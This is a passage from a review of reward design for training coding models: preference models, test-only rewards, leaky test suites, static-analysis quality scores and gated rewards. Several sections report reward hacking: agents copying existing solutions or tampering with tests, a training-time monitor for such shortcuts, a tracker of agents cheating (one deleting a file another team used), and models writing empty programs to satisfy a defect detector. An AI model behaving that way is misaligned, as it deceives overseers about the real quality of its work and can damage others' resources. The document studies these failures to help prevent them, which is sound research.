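Training reduces the loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that people would prefer the program they chose. If this program scores 2 points higher than the other, $P$ is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, $P$ is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model much more. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Paul and colleagues added a term that discourages very large scores, and another that keeps the model good at predicting the text of the preferred program.

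They collected more than 350,000 pairs. Many came from commits (saved changes to a project's code) that GitHub projects had merged. The version after the change counts as preferred and the version before as rejected, so past merge decisions become training data without new work by reviewers. Language models picked out changes with a single purpose, such as better security, and wrote a plausible task description for each pair. Other pairs came from programming contests or programs with deliberately inserted bugs.

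Paul and colleagues then tested their models and dozens of existing ones on about 8,900 other pairs. The table shows how often three of these models preferred the right program. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 58% | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
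| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 95% |

AceCodeRM was built for code, yet it did no better than guessing on security. Athene, a general-purpose model, was among the strongest existing reward models. The Themis results show that a reward model can learn to judge much more than correctness if its training pairs cover other qualities.

It also learns the mistakes in those pairs. If the maintainers overlooked a vulnerability present both before and after a change, the model learns nothing about it from that pair. If a merged change made the code slower without anyone noticing, the model may learn the wrong lesson. Testing would often miss such errors, because the same procedure produced about nine in ten of the test pairs for readability and nearly eight in ten of those for security. The test pairs came from different projects and later years, so the models could not just have memorized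 them, but any bias in the procedure would affect both the training and test pairs.

Most of the reward models were also poor at ranking programs by how close they were to correct. This is a serious weakness for GRPO, because the attempts in a group are often all slightly wrong.

Surface features can mislead a model that only reads code. Liu and colleagues trained two small preference models on programs without comments. When they put the comments back into the test programs, accuracy at judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Kadam cites research outside coding in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers, a weakness that also affects language models used as judges.

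Fetanat (2026) reports a more extreme failure in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*. Qwen-2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model acting as the judge, approved 61% of the programs that Python could not parse, compared with 83% of those that it could. The programs came from a copy of a smaller model that had, for unknown reasons, begun to produce invalid Python, mostly with an extra or mismatched closing bracket. None of the invalid programs passed the tests. The judge dates from 2024. A developer's editor would normally highlight such an error, and an automatic syntax check would catch it with very little computation.

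### Better conditions for reviewers

Some practitioners can judge code better than students given ten minutes or anonymous voters. The METR study showed that maintainers who know a project well can add information that test results don't provide.

Being able to run code is less help in judging it than it seems. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the trained model's programs, but the programs passed the few simple tests the students wrote. A thorough test suite would have immediately shown that many of those programs were wrong.

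Explicit criteria also help, at least for models. When Liu and colleagues removed the stated criterion from the prompt, the accuracy of their two preference models on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model averaged 89.8% accuracy when the prompt named only the relevant criterion and 88.2% when it listed all five. A rubric also made the Qwen Team's human graders of web pages agree more. But naming a criterion doesn't make up for missing expertise. Liu and colleagues' developers were judging security specifically, and they still called three-quarters of the pairs a tie.

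None of these studies gave the same reviewers the same programs with and without test results, so we don't know how much the results would help. Wen and colleagues also say their work is limited by a lack of evaluators with differing levels of skill. Specialists in security or performance might have done much better than the generalists in these experiments, but their time would cost more than $6 a pair.

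## Training on test results alone

Training on test results alone is appealing because tests cost far less than specialist reviewers. Economists and AI researchers have both worked out what tends to happen to valuable qualities that such a reward omits.

### Why omitted qualities should suffer

Suppose a programmer has 10 units of effort to spend on a piece of code. They put $x$ units into what the tests check and the remaining $y = 10 - x$ into making the code readable. To its owner, the code is worth

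$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, so the best split is even, with a value of $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. But if the owner rewards only $\sqrt{x}$, the programmer earns the most by putting all 10 units into the tests, and the value drops to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

Most of this loss comes from moving the last unit from readability to tests. A programmer who starts with 2 units on tests and 8 on readability produces code worth 4.24, so the reward at first moves them toward the best split. Going from 5 units on tests to 9 then lowers the code's value by only 0.47, while adding the tenth lowers it by 0.84. An owner who looked at the code early would conclude that the reward was working well.

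In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but an agent's reward depends on only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. They assume that the person always prefers more of any attribute, that the reward always increases with each attribute it includes, and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between attributes. The agent increases its reward as far as the resources allow.

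If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. How much the person loses depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the programmer's case, the lowest level is zero effort on readability, so the loss stops at 1.31. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

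A content recommendation system illustrates this. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. When the reward included only revenue and engagement, the total value rose at first and then fell. Rewarding any other pair also did harm in the end.

The harm disappears if the attributes the reward omits stay fixed. If the programmer must keep the code as readable as it was, extra effort on the tests can come only from effort they were wasting, so any gain in reward is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard in practice, because the set of attributes to protect is large and partly unknown.

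### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

Economists had studied the same problem in pay schemes. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the exam tested.

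In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. If the two tasks draw on the same limited effort, even a small bonus for punctuality shifts all the effort to punctuality. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

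But tasks don't always compete. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and an accurate measurement of the first, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task changes the cost to the worker of more effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The employer should pay less for the measured task than it is worth if the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive), and more if they help each other ($C_{12}$ is negative).

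The effects of training on test results alone depend a lot on whether correctness and readability compete. A model that uses most of a limited output for tidying has less left for debugging, but clear code is also easier to debug, including for the model that wrote it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work even when it doesn't raise their pay. Teachers, for example, teach some higher-level thinking anyway, but a strong incentive to do something else can lead them to teach less of it. Coding models start reinforcement learning in a similar position, because they have already learned many good habits from large amounts of human code. Training on tests could weaken these habits.

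The economists' remedy is to weaken the incentive, but shrinking the reward doesn't do this in GRPO. Cutting every reward to a tenth also cuts the mean and standard deviation to a tenth, so the advantages stay the same. The developer has to train for fewer steps, make each update smaller, or add a penalty for moving away from the original model instead.

### When the prediction weakens

The proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes a reward that always rises with the rewarded attributes. A pass-or-fail reward stops rising once every test passes. Suppose 6 of the programmer's 10 units are enough to pass. How the programmer uses the other 4 doesn't affect the reward, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages spending them on readability. The code could be worth anything from 2.45, if the programmer wastes those units, to 4.45, if they all go into readability.

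GRPO has the same blind spot. If every rollout in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, however much the programs differ in quality. If some pass and some fail, quality can change, but only through its connection with passing. Let $q_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ has some quality, such as clear variable names, and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that have the quality gives

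$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i q_i = G \cdot \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r, q)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The covariance $\mathrm{cov}(r, q)$ is positive if clear names are more common among passing rollouts than among failing ones, and negative if they are less common.

Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. If two passing and two failing rollouts have clear names, their advantages sum to 0, and the update doesn't push clear names in either direction. If one passing and three failing rollouts have them, the sum is −2, and the update tends to make clear names rarer. If three passing and one failing rollout have them, the sum is +2, and a reward based only on tests improves the naming. So a test reward pushes a quality down only when rollouts with that quality pass less often than the others.

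Training on test results alone could encourage either messy or clear code. Merging two nearly identical functions might break a test that used to pass, so copying code is safer than reorganizing it. Extra checks for inputs that never occur rarely make a test fail and occasionally help a program pass. But an agent that has to return to its own code twenty steps later may well do better if the code is clear.

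The pressure also fades on tasks that the model has mastered. If each of eight attempts passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This chance is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.9 and 8% when $p$ is 0.99. Replacing easy tasks with harder ones restores the pressure.

Code quality can drift even when the reward does not consistently push it in one direction. The weights that an update changes also affect naming, structure and style, and in a group of eight responses these will often happen to correlate with passing. The reward does not correct the resulting changes. The algorithm may also have side effects. Kadam cites a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones, but knows of no study that has directly measured whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

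### Weak tests and a small model

Weak tests leave even correctness partly unmeasured. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training.

The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 exercises. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original "leaky" tests, and five rewarded it for passing the extra "hardened" tests. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything except the reward was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data.

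Afterwards, both versions attempted 292 new exercises, and Zhang scored their solutions with the extra tests. The version trained on hardened tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points.

This limits the average harm but doesn't rule it out. Both versions scored only about two points higher than the original model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain from training.

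Among the programs that passed the leaky tests during training, the share that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests have faults of their own. Zhang classified all 2,821 failing programs by written rules and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a margin from about 36% to 61%. So roughly 7% of the rewards went to programs with bugs.

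The false positives were concentrated in exercises that Zhang had flagged before training. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check flagged 77 of the 250 exercises. On the flagged exercises, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A developer could use the same check to find the weakest tests before training.

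Zhang argues that the share stayed flat because training mostly selected mistakes the model was already making. In the exercises with the most persistent false positives, the untrained models usually produced the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs also varied a lot. All 55 confirmed wrong programs in the largest such cluster were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. When a correct program and a false positive appear in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the reward does not favor the wrong one.

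This doesn't work in every group. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only code that failed the extra tests. Even so, the false positives' share of the groups did not grow.

The number of wrong programs that pass the tests can rise while their share of all passing programs stays flat, because the model may pass more often. Zhang ran a longer experiment of 800 steps with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families. The share did not grow in either, although a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. By one estimate, the number of false positives per attempt rose in the Llama runs, mostly early on.

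The leaky tests clearly distorted the apparent progress of the training. The version trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward than the other but had no matching advantage on new exercises. A developer watching only the training reward would have picked the wrong version.

The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used did much more harm. But they trained a larger model on harder problems, and much more incorrect code can pass two easy tests. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which researchers deliberately added systematic false positives to the reward, and the results ranged from stalled progress to collapse. The small effect in Zhang's experiment is therefore encouraging for one mildly flawed test suite, but it is little evidence about worse ones.

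### Agents that find shortcuts

Zhang's models could only write a short function. An agent that works in a whole codebase can also pass the tests by finding an existing solution rather than writing its own, or by interfering with the tests. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen Team, studies these shortcuts using Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's own models.

After removing the most obvious sources of leaked answers from the training tasks, the team reviewed how Qwen-Turbo behaved on them. Attempts in which the model interfered with the tests passed less often than the average of 60.0%, but attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time. The latter made up only 4.3% of all attempts, but a test reward reinforces behavior that passes more often than the alternatives.

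The team then compared training with and without a monitor. The monitor searched the full record of each attempt, including its commands, file access and network access, for known signs of a shortcut. When it found one, the training system penalized the attempt. An AI reviewer regularly inspected new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor didn't yet cover, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

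The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the next two.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Used a detected shortcut, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on test passes than the monitored model, but twenty points lower on clean passes. The difference was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where more than half of the unmonitored model's attempts involved a detected shortcut. The training curves show that without the monitor, the test pass rate could keep rising while the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training.

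The twenty-point difference probably overstates the monitor's benefit. The same monitor was used to train the second model and to determine which passes were clean, so passes that used shortcuts it couldn't detect were counted as clean. The second model may have learned to avoid only the shortcuts the monitor could detect. The clean rate also counts all of the first model's flagged attempts as failures, though some might have succeeded without the shortcut, so it may underestimate what that model could do.

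Still, only a very large measurement error could explain away a drop in shortcuts from 38% to 1%. Training without the monitor produced a model that often took shortcuts, and the test results did not show this.

The Qwen and Zhang results differ mainly because of what the models could do and what the tests rewarded. Zhang's false positives were separate mistakes on separate exercises, so learning to make one didn't help with the next. Looking up an existing solution can work on thousands of tasks, so the rewards from all of them strengthen the same behavior. In Zhang's groups, a wrong program that passed also earned no more than a correct one, whereas Qwen-Turbo passed more often by looking up the answer than by doing ordinary work.

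Another difference is that Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained them briefly and makes no claims about larger ones. Zhang also looked for wrong programs, whereas the Qwen Team looked for improper ways of getting a program, which may itself be correct. Stronger tests would help catch wrong programs, but a copied solution passes any fair test, so the Qwen Team had to watch the process as well as the result.

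### How often current models cheat

Released models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

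| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes directly from Gray Swan, and the others come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

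The tracker measures finished models, which have been through many kinds of training, and some of its scenarios have little to do with code, so these rates can't show how much of the cheating comes from test rewards. Some highly capable agents rarely cheat, but the high rates among other models show that the problem has not gone away as models have improved. It may also spread beyond coding, since InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

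### Speed when only correctness counts

Speed is a good quality for testing the theory because a computer can measure it even when the reward ignores it. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,413 programming tasks where performance matters. Each task came with a simple baseline program and a faster one written by a human expert.

One version of the model earned the same reward for every correct program, regardless of speed, and none for incorrect ones. Another used RLPF (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), which gives a failed program at most 0.10, depending on how far it got before failing, and a correct one at least 0.15. Faster programs earn more, based on how much of the gap between the baseline's running time and the expert's they close, with small bonuses for beating either time. For example, if the baseline takes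 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a correct program that takes 6 seconds closes half the gap and earns 0.50, plus 0.16 for beating the baseline.

Jing and colleagues tested every version on 306 new tasks. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and "slow" means no faster than the baseline.

| Reward during training | Correct programs | Correct and faster than baseline | Slow share of correct programs |
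| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 34 | 25 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 116 | 97 | 16.4% |
| RLPF | 167 | 142 | 15.0% |

Training for correctness alone left more than a third of the correct programs slow, compared with 15.0% under RLPF. That share was higher than in the original model, but this isn't clear evidence that the training made the model worse at writing fast code. The original model solved only 34 tasks, probably easier ones, and with so few programs its true slow share could be anywhere from about 15% to 43%. The number of fast programs also almost quadrupled as the model got better at writing correct code. The training seems to have left a good deal of possible speed unused rather than made the model worse.

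Each version had only one training run, so small differences mean little. When Jing and colleagues removed either of the two small speed bonuses from RLPF, the share of correct programs fell from 54.6% to about 40%. Such a surprisingly large drop from a small change suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. The difference in the slow share is more convincing, because it was between 15% and 22% for every version with some reward for speed.

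### Variety among solutions

Training on tests can also make a model's solutions more alike. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding only correctness. They compared solutions to the same problem using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores superficial changes such as new variable names. In 2,745 before-and-after comparisons, variety fell in 57.2% and rose in 36.1%. The average fall was small: 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

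A correctness reward strengthens each successful solution separately, so an approach that already succeeds often gets strengthened more often than a rarer one that is just as good. This mechanism is different from competition for effort. Losing the rarer approach may not matter to someone who needs a single working program, but it does matter to a developer who asks for several attempts and hopes that at least one will work.

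When Le Bronnec and colleagues added a reward for variety, the chance that a single attempt would pass rose by an average of 16.4 points, compared with 9.5 points when they rewarded only correctness. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, variety and correctness helped each other here, at least during training, so rewarding correctness alone improved it less than rewarding both.

### The missing evidence on readability

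Hardly any studies have directly measured how test-only training affects readability. Kadam's review covers 628 studies of techniques for improving code beyond correctness, and only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Researchers who care only about passing tests have even less reason to measure readability. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from control runs in experiments that add a code-quality score to the reward.

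An experiment with grade-school mathematics problems suggests that the risk is real. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding language models only for correct final answers could make their written solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a smaller model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. As training went on, people working under time limits became more accurate at checking the larger model's solutions.

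This supports the theory's prediction for a quality close to readability, but a worked answer to a school problem is very different from a codebase. A reader checks the worked answer once, while developers may have to change code for years. Tests also run the code itself, whereas a reward for the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so written mathematical reasoning could become strange more easily than code that has to run.

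Evidence from finished models is mixed. The link Kadam found between general capability and maintainability doesn't fit the idea that test rewards steadily make code less maintainable. Kadam also cites an analysis by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, that found no direct correlation between how often a model passed tests and how many problems its passing programs contained. But when agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the code usually becomes wordier and worse structured. None of these results isolates the effect of test rewards, because developers also train their models on human-written code and people's preferences.

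## Adding a code-quality score to the test reward

To keep training from neglecting readability, a developer can measure it and add the measurement to the reward. Static analyzers can list the issues in a short program in about a second, without a human reviewer. But some obvious ways of combining this score with the test results reward broken code more than working code.

### A quality score from static analysis

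Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built an analyzer for Python that runs several existing tools in parallel, along with checks of their own. It looks for overly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, unsafe handling of input, slow operations inside loops and error handlers that catch too much. Each issue has a severity, and each severity has a weight. If $W$ is the sum of the weights of all the issues in a program, the quality score is

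$$q = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

| Severity | Weight | Score of a program with one such issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Info | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Low | 1 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| High | 5 | 0.17 |
| Critical | 10 | 0.09 |

A program with no issues scores 1. The first issue lowers the score by far the most. One low-severity issue halves it, while the tenth lowers it only from 0.100 to 0.091. So the model gains a lot by removing the last issue from a nearly clean program and almost nothing by removing one from a program with many. Ten low-severity issues also lower the score as much as one critical issue. Because $W$ counts issues rather than issues per line, short programs have an advantage, and the analyzer has hardly anything to flag in an empty program.

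The full reward for a rollout is

$$r = 0.2f + 0.3c + 0.5q$$

where $f$ measures whether the answer is a single well-formed block of code, and $c$ is the share of tests that the code passes.

Robeyns and Aitchison found the usual collections of exercises too simple, because a short algorithm offers few chances to mishandle a password or an error. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new tasks, each with starter code, an ideal solution and tests, and trained three small models with GRPO on 200 of these tasks. As a control, they also trained each model without the quality term. The table shows the final scores on tasks held back from training.

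| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

If every Qwen program had either no issues or one low-severity issue, the rise from 0.766 to 0.878 would mean that the share with an issue fell from 47% to 24%. These final scores compare two trained models, so we can't tell from them whether the control run made quality worse or left it unchanged.

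OLMo, the smallest model, scored 0.088 lower in correctness than the control run, a drop of almost 30%. The paper nevertheless concludes that correctness did not suffer. Under the reward's weights, OLMo's gain in quality outweighed its loss in correctness. The gain added 0.5 × 0.073, or about 0.037, while the loss subtracted 0.3 × 0.088, or about 0.026.

To check that the models weren't just gaming the analyzer, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of Qwen programs, one from each run, and asked which was of higher quality, without telling them which run each came from. The annotators preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the quality reward changed something people can see. In the paper's main example, the quality-trained model left out an unused import, added type hints (notes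 on the kinds of data a function takes and returns) and handled empty input at the start.

However, the annotators judged quality, not whether the code worked, and they saw only programs from Qwen, whose correctness had improved. Asking about OLMo's programs would have been more informative, since people might well have preferred tidier programs that worked less often.

### When broken code earns more than working code

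Consider a program that has no issues but fails every test. It earns 0.2 for its format, nothing for correctness and 0.5 for quality, or 0.70 in total. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity issue earns

$$0.2 + 0.3 + \frac{0.5}{1 + 2.5} \approx 0.64$$

So the broken program gets the higher reward. This happens whenever the working program's issues add up to more than 1.5, so even two low-severity issues are enough.

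A gate fixes this by counting quality only if the program passes all the tests. The broken program then earns 0.20, and the working one still earns 0.64.

The effect on training is clearest in a whole group. Suppose that out of eight rollouts, two are correct and clean, two are correct with one medium issue, and four are clean but fail every test. The GRPO formula gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Advantage with the weighted sum | Advantage with the gate |
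| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and clean | +1.71 | +1.46 |
| Correct, one medium issue | −0.84 | +0.39 |
| Clean, fails every test | −0.43 | −0.93 |

With the weighted sum, training discourages the flawed but working program about twice as strongly as the broken one. With the gate, training encourages both working programs, the clean one more strongly.

Qwen and Llama's programs still did not become less correct under the weighted sum, probably because most were already fairly clean. A correct program with a quality score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.90, well above 0.70, so the order reverses only when the working program has more serious issues. OLMo passed far fewer tests to begin with, so writing cleaner code was probably an easier way to raise its reward than passing more tests.

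Raising the weight on correctness helps but doesn't solve the problem. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for quality, a clean program that fails every test can no longer outscore one that passes them all. But a clean program that passes 80% of the tests earns 0.88, which is still more than the 0.86 earned by a fully correct program with a medium issue.

### Type checks, security and empty programs

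Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe a similar system called REAL. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward, not with other attempts at the same task. The hybrid reward is

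$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) c$$

Here $q$ is 1 if a detector finds no defects and 0 if it finds any, $c$ is the share of tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of $q$ and $c$. Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1.

REAL averages the two parts ($\alpha = 0.5$), so a clean program that fails every test gets the same reward, 0.5, as a correct program with one defect. Because $q$ is all or nothing, fixing four of a program's five defects leaves $q$ at 0.

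For security, the detector traces whether user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard. For maintainability, REAL uses the type checker MyPy to find missing type annotations and operations on the wrong kind of data. In one example, MyPy flagged an attempt to divide text by a number in a temperature converter.

Type checking finds real bugs, but it covers only a small part of maintainability. For the function that removes duplicate customer numbers, the one-line dictionary version would earn no quality reward because it has no type annotations, while the tedious nested loops would earn the full reward once someone annotated them.

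Yao and colleagues also trained models on only one of the reward's two parts. These runs provide some of the missing evidence on how test-only training affects other qualities. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on SafeSQL (database tasks) and APPS+ (algorithmic problems).

| Reward during training | SafeSQL: correct | SafeSQL: secure | SafeSQL: both | APPS+: correct | APPS+: passes type check | APPS+: both |
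| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 65% | 88% | 59% | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Quality only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 86% | 100% | 86% | 67% | 92% | 62% |

Training on tests alone made the programs written for the database tasks much less secure. The number of secure programs fell from 75 out of 85 to 5. It also fell from 39 to 7 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 46 to 4 for the smallest, so the drop was probably not due to one unlucky run. The test-only reward didn't use the detector, so gaming the detector can't explain the drop. However, the detector tends to flag too much, so some of the flagged programs may have been safe.

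A likely explanation is that pasting the user's input directly into a query is a simple way to get the right rows back, and the tests didn't penalize it. By contrast, the share of APPS+ programs that passed type checking changed by less than one percentage point in the two larger models and fell from 22% to 17% in the smallest. This fits the prediction that a test reward harms a quality only when programs with that quality pass the tests less often.

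The hybrid reward recovered the lost security with almost no loss of correctness for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model lost more correctness on SecCodePLT+, a broader set of security tasks, where 59% of its programs were correct with the hybrid reward and 73% with tests alone. On APPS+, though, even the smallest model wrote correct programs more often with the hybrid reward than with tests alone.

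Methods that take less compute did worse on APPS+. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model for maintainable code raised its type-check pass rate only from 16% to 23%. Training it to imitate maintainable solutions raised the rate to 87% but lowered correctness from 59% to 53%.

These quality figures come from the same detector that supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to satisfy that detector. Yao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with security tests instead of the detector as the quality half of the reward. The detector rated 47% of that model's SecCodePLT+ programs secure, compared with 83% for the model trained with the detector, but using the detector to score both models favors the one trained with it.

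The quality-only rewards show why the tests are necessary. In an early experiment on another dataset, a model trained only for quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, and the detector found no defects in them. The later quality-only runs were mostly less extreme, but the smallest model came close to this behavior on APPS+. 99.8% of its programs passed the type check, while the number that passed the tests fell from 102 out of 519 to 23.

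### Counting quality only after the tests pass

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, built a gate into the reward itself. Their quality score rates the reasoning that a model writes before its code, not the code, but the same formula would work for either. The reward is

$$R = R^f + R^o + R^o R^t$$

$R^f$ is 1 if the answer has the right format, and $R^o$ is 1 only if the code passes every test. $R^t$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a reward model that judges the reasoning. When the code fails, $R^o$ and the last term are both 0, so a well-formatted answer earns 1 however good its reasoning is. If the code passes, the same answer earns from 2 for the worst reasoning to 3 for the best.

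The gate also gives the model something to learn when every attempt passes, because the attempts with better reasoning earn more.

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward. It averaged 57.4% on several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on tests and format alone and 50.4% before training.

A later version of the paper, retitled *ReCode*, compares the gate with two alternatives over 500 training steps. One adds the reasoning score whether or not the code works, and the other, a softer gate, multiplies it by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the strict gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated, so the model had apparently learned to raise its reasoning score without writing better programs. With the strict gate, the score rose slowly and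 the code improved too.

A learned reward model is probably easier to exploit than a static analyzer, because almost any change in wording can affect its score. An analyzer applies fixed rules, but REAL's empty programs show that those can be exploited too.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for using gates. When one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of the weights. Weighting the harder goal more heavily can make up for this, but only if the difference in weights is very large, and sometimes not even then. Quality may often be the easier goal in coding. In one REAL run on database tasks, the quality reward leveled off before the test reward did, and the model learned to handle user input safely while its queries still returned the wrong rows.

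### What each rule lets the model trade away

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) still uses a weighted sum, which combines test results, findings from the Python checker Ruff and other terms, each with an adjustable weight. Masud and colleagues recommend constraints or a correctness filter for code generation and program repair, where the code can be run. For tasks such as code completion, where it often can't be, they recommend normalized weighted sums.

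The table applies four rules to the same three programs, using the weights of Robeyns and Aitchison for the first two.

| Rule | Clean, fails every test | Correct, one medium issue | Correct and clean | What the model can trade away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | Correctness for quality, in any program |
| Gate | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.00 | Some of its pass rate for better quality in the programs that pass |
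| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither within a program, but near misses earn nothing |
| Minimum pass rate | Varies | Varies | Highest | Correctness for quality, down to the minimum |

With the weighted sum, a given increase in the quality score always offsets the same drop in the test pass rate. Failing 10% of the tests lowers the reward by 0.03, and a 0.06 increase in the quality score makes up for it.

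The gate rules out this exchange between a passing program and a failing one, but the model can still make it across many attempts. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time with an average quality of 0.50 when it passes, and its other attempts fail every test. Its average reward is

$$0.2 + 0.60 \times (0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.50) = 0.53$$

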